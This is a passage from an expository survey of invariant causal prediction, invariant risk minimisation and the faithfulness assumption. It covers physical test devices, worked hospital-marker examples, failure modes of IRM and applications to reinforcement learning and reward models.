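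*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports a test that addresses that question more directly. A set covering machine is a classifier that combines simple yes-or-no rules, and the paper adds an invariance test to decide which rules to use. Among the first ten features selected, the invariant version included more causal features than the ordinary one on four of six real datasets, and the same number on a fifth. This is modest evidence that invariance helps identify causes, and it depends on the accuracy of the causal labels.

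### Machines with known causes

Physical devices remove much of the doubt about labels. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices that the three researchers built for testing statistical methods. The light tunnel, which Zhang and colleagues later used to compare methods for finding causes, has a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and several light sensors. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch and several barometers. Experimenters can set many of the variables directly and check the causal graph with randomised experiments.

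In one test, Gamella and colleagues predicted the reading of the first light sensor. They fitted linear regressions with increasing numbers of predictors and then changed the light source, the sensor settings and the angle of a polariser. A regression on the three colour settings of the light source, which directly cause the reading, had the most stable error. Regressions with more variables did better under the training conditions but worse when an intervention affected one of the added variables.

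Always predicting the average training value uses no features, so it corresponds to the empty set. As the graph implies, its error stayed the same in every environment except those where the experimenters changed the light source.

This is the clearest evidence among these studies that an invariant set can exist in a real system and that using it protects predictions. It supports the step from the graph to the data, which relies on the Markov condition. Faithfulness concerns the step from the data to the graph. Testing it would require running an invariance test on every feature set and checking whether any set that passes leaves a path open in the known graph.

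Gamella and colleagues also tried to recover the whole graph from data. The score-based search GES found about 60% of the arrows in the light tunnel. It had trouble with some small additional lights, whose effects are visible only when the main source is dim or the polarisers block most of its light. These effects are real examples of the weak dependences that strong faithfulness rules out.

The polarisers caused a different problem. The light that passes through both is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them. If the angle varies evenly between −90° and 90°, its correlation with the light is zero, even though the angle determines whether any light gets through. A method that uses only correlations would miss this effect at any sample size.

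The wind tunnel could be used to test faithfulness under regulation. In one configuration, the computer keeps adjusting the fans to hold the air pressure in the tunnel constant, much as the thermostat did on the hospital ward. An experimenter could open the hatch with the controller on and again with it off, measure how much of the hatch's effect on pressure the controller removes, and see whether an invariance test accepts a set that the graph rules out. Changes in the outside air pressure affect all the barometers, so they act as a natural hidden confounder.

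Gamella and colleagues warn that a method that works on such devices may still fail in larger systems. The known graph may also be missing arrows for effects that were too weak for their experiments to detect.

### Why a failure rarely identifies the broken assumption

If a feature set passes the invariance test at the recorded hospitals but a policy based on it does badly at a new one, the failure could have several explanations, and testing each one requires different evidence.

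| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The test used too few patients | The set fails with more data from the same hospitals |
| The recorded hospitals were too alike, or their differences cancelled | The set still passes with more data from the same hospitals, but fails when the analyst adds the new one |
| The new hospital changes the reward directly, for example through better nursing | Every set fails when the analyst adds the new hospital |
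| The new patients are unlike any on record | The policy does well for familiar kinds of patients and badly for the others |

Even this evidence may not be enough. In the blood marker example, every set failed once the data included the third hospital, but every set would also fail if a hospital changed the reward directly. An analyst therefore can't tell from the tests alone whether the laboratory or the nursing is different.

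Researchers can narrow down the cause if they control part of the system. In the warfarin experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues chose the proxy's scale in each cluster, so they could make the scales differ more and rerun the analysis with cluster 3 held out. If the method then dropped the proxy, this would support their view that the original difference was too small to detect. Nastl and Hardt can't do this with survey data, where wrong labels, hidden confounders and mild shifts could each have produced the results they found.

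Another approach is to simulate a system in which the assumptions hold and compare it with the real one. In 2025, *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* did this for methods that try to recover causal variables from raw measurements such as images. Some of the methods assume a particular relation between the variables and the measurements that did not hold in the real data. But most of the methods also failed on a simple synthetic version of the system, so the broken assumption can't fully explain their poor results.

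## Features learned by neural networks

A blood test result is a named variable that an analyst can keep or drop, but an X-ray consists of thousands of pixels. No pixel means the same thing in every image, so testing sets of pixels for invariance makes little sense. A neural network instead computes features from the pixels, and these features form a representation, written Φ(X). ICP searches a finite list of feature sets, whereas a learner that looks for an invariant representation searches an infinite family of functions.

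### Hidden states behind changing observations

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied ICP to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards given less weight.

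In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation X, such as a camera image, instead of the state S. Environments differ only in how the state produces the observation. For example, moving a robot's camera or changing the wallpaper changes the image but not the dishes the robot has to wash. Different states never produce the same observation, even in different environments.

The graph for a single step is e → X ← S → R, which resembles the blood marker problem except that here the observation X determines the state S. Holding X fixed opens the path at the collider but also fixes S, so the reward has the same distribution in every environment. The function that maps each observation back to its state is therefore always an invariant representation. The difficulty is that a new environment produces observations the agent has never seen, such as a kitchen with green wallpaper when all the training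 kitchens had red or blue.

Zhang and colleagues assume that "the sources of variability between environments do not affect reward". They also consider a relaxed version in which the background changes over time differently across environments, but still may not affect the expected reward. This assumption excludes the hard case e → U → R, in which the environment shifts a hidden cause of the reward. The model also excludes a hidden trait that the image only partly reveals, because one image could then come from states with different rewards.

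### Two methods and their guarantees

If the observation is a list of variables, the first method runs ICP on the reward, then on each variable it has found, and continues until it finds no new ones. This finds indirect causes of the reward as well as direct ones, which matters because the agent's return includes later rewards. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but their velocities affect later ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the set of all direct and indirect causes of the reward is enough to predict rewards and the future values of the variables in the set in every environment. The method finds this set with high probability if the relations are linear and the environments differ enough for ICP to identify every cause.

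The second method is for images. A network splits each observation into a code for the state and a code for everything specific to the environment. It learns to predict the next image from both codes and the reward from the state code alone. Meanwhile, a classifier learns to identify the environment from the state code, and the network learns to make the classifier fail.

This last part can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because it pushes the features to have the same distribution in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) points out that a true cause may have different distributions in different environments. If one hospital has sicker patients, for example, a code that contains no information about the hospital must also lose some information about illness. The problem is less serious in a block MDP, where the states follow the same dynamics in every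 environment.

For learned features, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted return is at most

(J_R + γL·J_D)/(1 − γ),

where J_R and J_D are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and L limits how sharply the value can change between similar states. With γ = 0.99 and a perfect prediction of the next state, a reward error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 in the return. The largest errors include those on observations from new environments, so accurate predictions in training do not make the bound small.

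The experiments were small:

| Task | Environments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from three variables, one of them irrelevant | Three for training; new ones fix the irrelevant variable at other values | ICP removed the variable and the predictor had no extra error; ordinary regression could be wrong by any amount |
| Predict the next image of a simulated running cheetah | Two background colours for training, two new ones | Lower error than training on one colour or pooling both |
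| Imitate an expert from images of the cheetah | Two camera angles for training, one new | Error grew, but more slowly than with the other methods |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Extra inputs equal to the state times 1 or 2 in training, times 3 in the test | Much smaller loss of performance than with pooled training |

The last task comes closest to offering a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues added a little noise to the true state and none to the extra inputs, so relying on the extra inputs helps in training but fails in the test. None of these tasks has a shifted hidden variable that affects the reward.

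### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for learned features, does not require the features to have the same distribution everywhere. It looks for a representation Φ and a predictor w that solve the following problem:

- minimise the total prediction error of w(Φ(X)) over the recorded environments,
- on condition that, given Φ, no other predictor would do better than w in any one of them.

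With squared error, the condition means that the average of R given Φ(X) is the same in every environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) gives an example in which X₁ causes R and R causes X₂. The noise in X₁ and in R has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. A regression on both features gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone has a slope of 1 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) would reject {X₁} because the residual variance changes, but IRM accepts {X₁} because it compares only the average of R given X₁.

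The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network. In the practical version, called IRMv1, Φ(X) is itself the prediction, and a penalty replaces the condition. With squared error, the penalty is zero when

E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − R)] = 0

in every environment. This means only that multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not improve them.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show how much weaker this is. In their example, R is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is R with its sign flipped 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ is R with its sign flipped 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in a new environment. The table gives half the mean squared error of three predictors.

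| Predictor | X₂ wrong 20% (training) | 25% (training) | 90% (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the weaker condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM uses only X₁, but the weaker version relies on X₂ even more than pooled training does. When X₁ is positive, the weaker version predicts 0.96 if X₂ is also positive and 0.29 if X₂ is negative. The true averages are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. In both environments, the first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low, and these errors cancel in the penalty. They cancel no matter how often X₂ is wrong, so adding environments does not remove this solution. A test that compared the averages separately for each prediction would reject it.

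Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured images of digits, where the digit corresponds to X₁ and the colour to X₂. Across 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 clearly outperformed pooled training on the original version of this task, where colour is the stronger signal in training. With the error rates in the table, the two methods did about equally well. IRM is also fragile in finite samples. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in another example by at most half a percentage point, IRM with the weaker condition returned a predictor that was always zero.

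### A mix of unstable markers that passes

The exact condition can fail too if there are more unstable features than environments. Return to the hidden trait U, with three blood markers instead of one:

R = U + noise

Xᵢ = γᵢU + noise, for i = 1, 2, 3

U and all the noise terms are normal with variance 1 at every hospital, but each hospital's laboratory has its own three values of γ. Suppose the records cover only the first two hospitals in the table. The last two columns give the average reward of two policies that choose between treatments with rewards U and −U, as in the bandit problem.

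| Hospital | γ₁ | γ₂ | γ₃ | Policy based on (X₁ + X₂ + X₃)/3 | Policy based on (X₁ + 3X₂ − X₃)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Third | −2 | 1 | −2 | −0.69 | 0.54 |
| Fourth | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.54 |

An analyst who tests sets of markers using data from the first two hospitals gets the right answer. All seven non-empty sets fail the test, and the empty set, which is the only d-invariant set, passes.

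A network can also compute the average of the three markers, M. The γ values add up to 3 at both hospitals, so M equals U plus noise of variance 1/3 at both. Among patients with M = m, recovery is normal with mean 0.75m and variance 1.25 at either hospital, so M passes any valid invariance test. M also has the same distribution at both hospitals, so a classifier couldn't use it to tell the hospitals apart, and the second method for block MDPs would not reject it either.

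Predicting recovery without any features gives a mean squared error of 2, and using M reduces this to 1.25. IRM minimises the error among the representations that meet its condition, so it will choose some mix of markers over the empty set. At the third hospital, M equals −U plus noise, and the policy based on M harms patients.

Adding the third hospital to the records rules out M but not every linear mix. The mix in the last column of the table equals U plus noise at all three hospitals. It passes the invariance test, but it earns less reward than M because it contains more noise. Only adding the fourth hospital rules out all linear mixes.

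Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind for a classification problem. Their data contain some features with a fixed relation to the outcome and d unstable ones, whose average for each outcome depends on the environment. For linear representations:

- With more than d environments, and barring special coincidences, every useful solution that meets IRM's condition ignores the unstable features.
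- With d or fewer, if the environments' averages are linearly independent, some solution uses a mix of unstable features, meets the condition and has a lower error than the best predictor that ignores them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues choose the mix's weights so that its average, divided by the variance of the noise, is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation and each unstable feature adds one unknown, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than unstable features. Some solutions use no reliable features, and the researchers show that these can still have a lower training error than the best reliable predictor.

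With nonlinear functions, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that uses only the reliable features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, one version differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four in a million training points, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a new environment far from the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled data, and it is wrong almost every time if the unstable features reverse strongly enough. This failure happens because the training data don't determine what the function does elsewhere, and it doesn't require any cancellation.

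### Removing "fake invariant" features

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, call such mixes fake invariant features and try to remove them. They add the learned mix to the causal graph as a separate variable and assume that, given the truly causal features, it carries no further information about the outcome. A second network then divides the learned features into one group that predicts the outcome well and another that predicts it badly.

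The faithfulness assumption doesn't fit the feature mixes that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe, which lower the error because they add information to the reliable features. In Chen and colleagues' equations, the causal and spurious features also depend on each other, and ordinary d-separation does not cover such loops.

The experiment used two training environments and images that combined a digit, a colour and a photograph. The colour served as the fake invariant feature and the photograph as an ordinary shortcut. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test images where neither the colour nor the photograph kept its training relation to the correct answer, and the average percentage over five standard collections of real images. InvRat and IIB are existing methods to which the new method was added.

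| Method | Digits with CIFAR photographs | Digits with COCO photographs | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 10.1 | 9.7 | 61.6 |
| IRM | 50.1 | 47.2 | 61.6 |
| InvRat | 60.9 | 51.3 | 61.3 |
| InvRat with the correction | 64.4 | 56.2 | 62.9 |
| IIB | 66.2 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| IIB with the correction | 68.4 | 62.4 | 64.4 |

The correction gained two to five percentage points on the artificial images and less than two on the real ones. Chen and colleagues built the artificial images to match their own graph, so these gains don't show that the method can remove a mix that adds information.

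### What the search does to the faithfulness assumption

A learner that chooses the weights on the three markers after seeing the hospitals can find an exact cancellation even when the original markers satisfy faithfulness, because for almost any pair of hospitals, some weights produce one. Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that exact cancellations have probability zero. This holds when the weights are fixed before the hospitals' coefficients are drawn, since almost no pair of hospitals then produces a cancellation.

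The mathematics for this argument comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues, but their theorem is about the IRM objective, so applying it to faithfulness is an inference. The argument also depends on which environments count. If the mix would fail at some future hospital, the recorded hospitals were too alike, in Saengkyongam and colleagues' terms, and faithfulness itself may still hold.

Kamath and colleagues come closest to stating when the usual defence holds. They consider features and outcomes with finitely many values, and environments that depend smoothly (strictly, analytically) on some parameters. Almost any two environments are enough to identify the representations that meet the exact IRM condition in every environment. This is because there are only finitely many distinct representations, and each has probability zero of meeting the condition in those two environments only by coincidence,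 so the probability that any of them does is also zero. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, where predictions can take any value, their proof needs infinitely many environments.

Digital images also have finitely many values, so the theorem formally applies to them if the environments are smooth enough. In practice it offers little protection, because there are so many possible representations that some will be too close to invariant for a test to reject them with any realistic sample.

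More environments help narrow the search if the functions are linear, but an analyst has to know roughly how many unstable features there are, and images may have a very large number. Restricting the functions also narrows the search. For example, with three markers and no mixing, there are only eight sets to test, and two hospitals were enough to find the right one.

A held-out environment is perhaps the most practical safeguard. Once the learner has fixed the weights, they can cancel at a new hospital only by chance, so the usual defence of faithfulness applies again. In the example, a test at the third hospital would reject M. But if the analyst keeps adjusting the network until it passes there, the third hospital becomes part of the training data. Kamath and colleagues note that the original IRM experiments chose the network's settings using results from the test environment. When they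 used the training environments instead, the selected network did worse on the original coloured digits than always predicting zero.

### Doing without environment labels

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, propose a method called TIVA that creates its own environments:

1. Find features that are independent of the outcome.
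2. Use them to split the data into groups, choosing the split that makes the current predictor look least invariant.
3. Train a predictor that is as close as possible to the best one in every group.

TIVA uses faithfulness to ensure that the split doesn't disturb the relation between the outcome and its direct causes. Under faithfulness, a feature that is independent of the outcome can't be one of its effects. By the Markov condition, the feature is then also independent of the outcome given the direct causes, so these causes remain invariant across the groups. Tan and colleagues prove that the method finds all the invariant features if, among other conditions, the splitting features are related to every unstable feature.

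A cancellation can break this argument. Suppose that

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

where X₁ and both noise terms are normal with variance 1. The difference X₂ − 2X₁ is independent of Y, because its covariance with Y is 2 − 2 = 0. But among cases with the same X₁, a larger difference means a larger Y on average. If we split the data by this difference, the true cause X₁ will look unstable.

In the theorem, TIVA only selects features from a list. Neither X₁ nor X₂ is independent of Y, so TIVA would not use either to split the data. But Tan and colleagues also apply the method to scrambled inputs, where it has to learn the splitting feature. TIVA could then learn this difference, and the second step would favour it because splitting on it makes the predictor look unstable. Faithfulness of the original variables does not rule this out.

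The theory also assumes that the noise in the outcome is independent of its direct causes. A hidden variable that affects both the outcome and one of those causes would violate this.

### Hidden confounders in reinforcement learning

Later work on reinforcement learning includes hidden confounders, but in the two examples here these affect the agent's observations, not the reward directly. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that drives a car. Traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night, because the sun and human activity affect both brightness and traffic. An agent that has learned to associate darkness with sparse traffic may drive badly on a busy night.

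One method trains an agent to learn which parts of the state affect the next state and the reward. It was tested on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one task, the agent had to lift a block that, during training, was always on the right if it was red and on the left if it was green. In the test, the colours switched sides. A standard agent failed, while the agent trained with this method succeeded.

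*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a goal along with the state. A hidden variable, such as the shape of the object to lift, affects both. An agent trained only on cubes may fail when the shape changes. Their method learns a causal graph of how the state changes and passes it to the policy along with a simplified state. In their experiments, the method generalised better than competing methods.

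They prove that the data determine this graph uniquely if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and the agent observes all the state variables. Usually these assumptions don't determine the direction of some arrows, but here every arrow runs from one time step to the next, so its direction is known.

The reward in this model is 1 if the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent observes both, so holding them fixed blocks every path from the hidden variable to the reward. A shift in the hidden variable can still produce unfamiliar combinations of state and goal, which is again a coverage problem. The problem would be harder if the object's unseen weight determined whether a lift counted as a success.

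The harder case, in which the environment affects the hidden variable, can also arise in reward models, which are networks that learn to score a language model's answers from people's choices between them. Suppose experts write harder questions than beginners and judge the answers more strictly, but nobody records who is an expert. Expertise (U) is then a hidden confounder, because it affects both the text and the score. If two groups of raters contain different shares of experts, the graph has the path e → U → R, and no representation is guaranteed to be invariant unless the text reveals expertise exactly. A learned feature could still pass the invariance test in both groups, as M did at two hospitals, so it would be worth testing the model on a third group whose data was not used in training.
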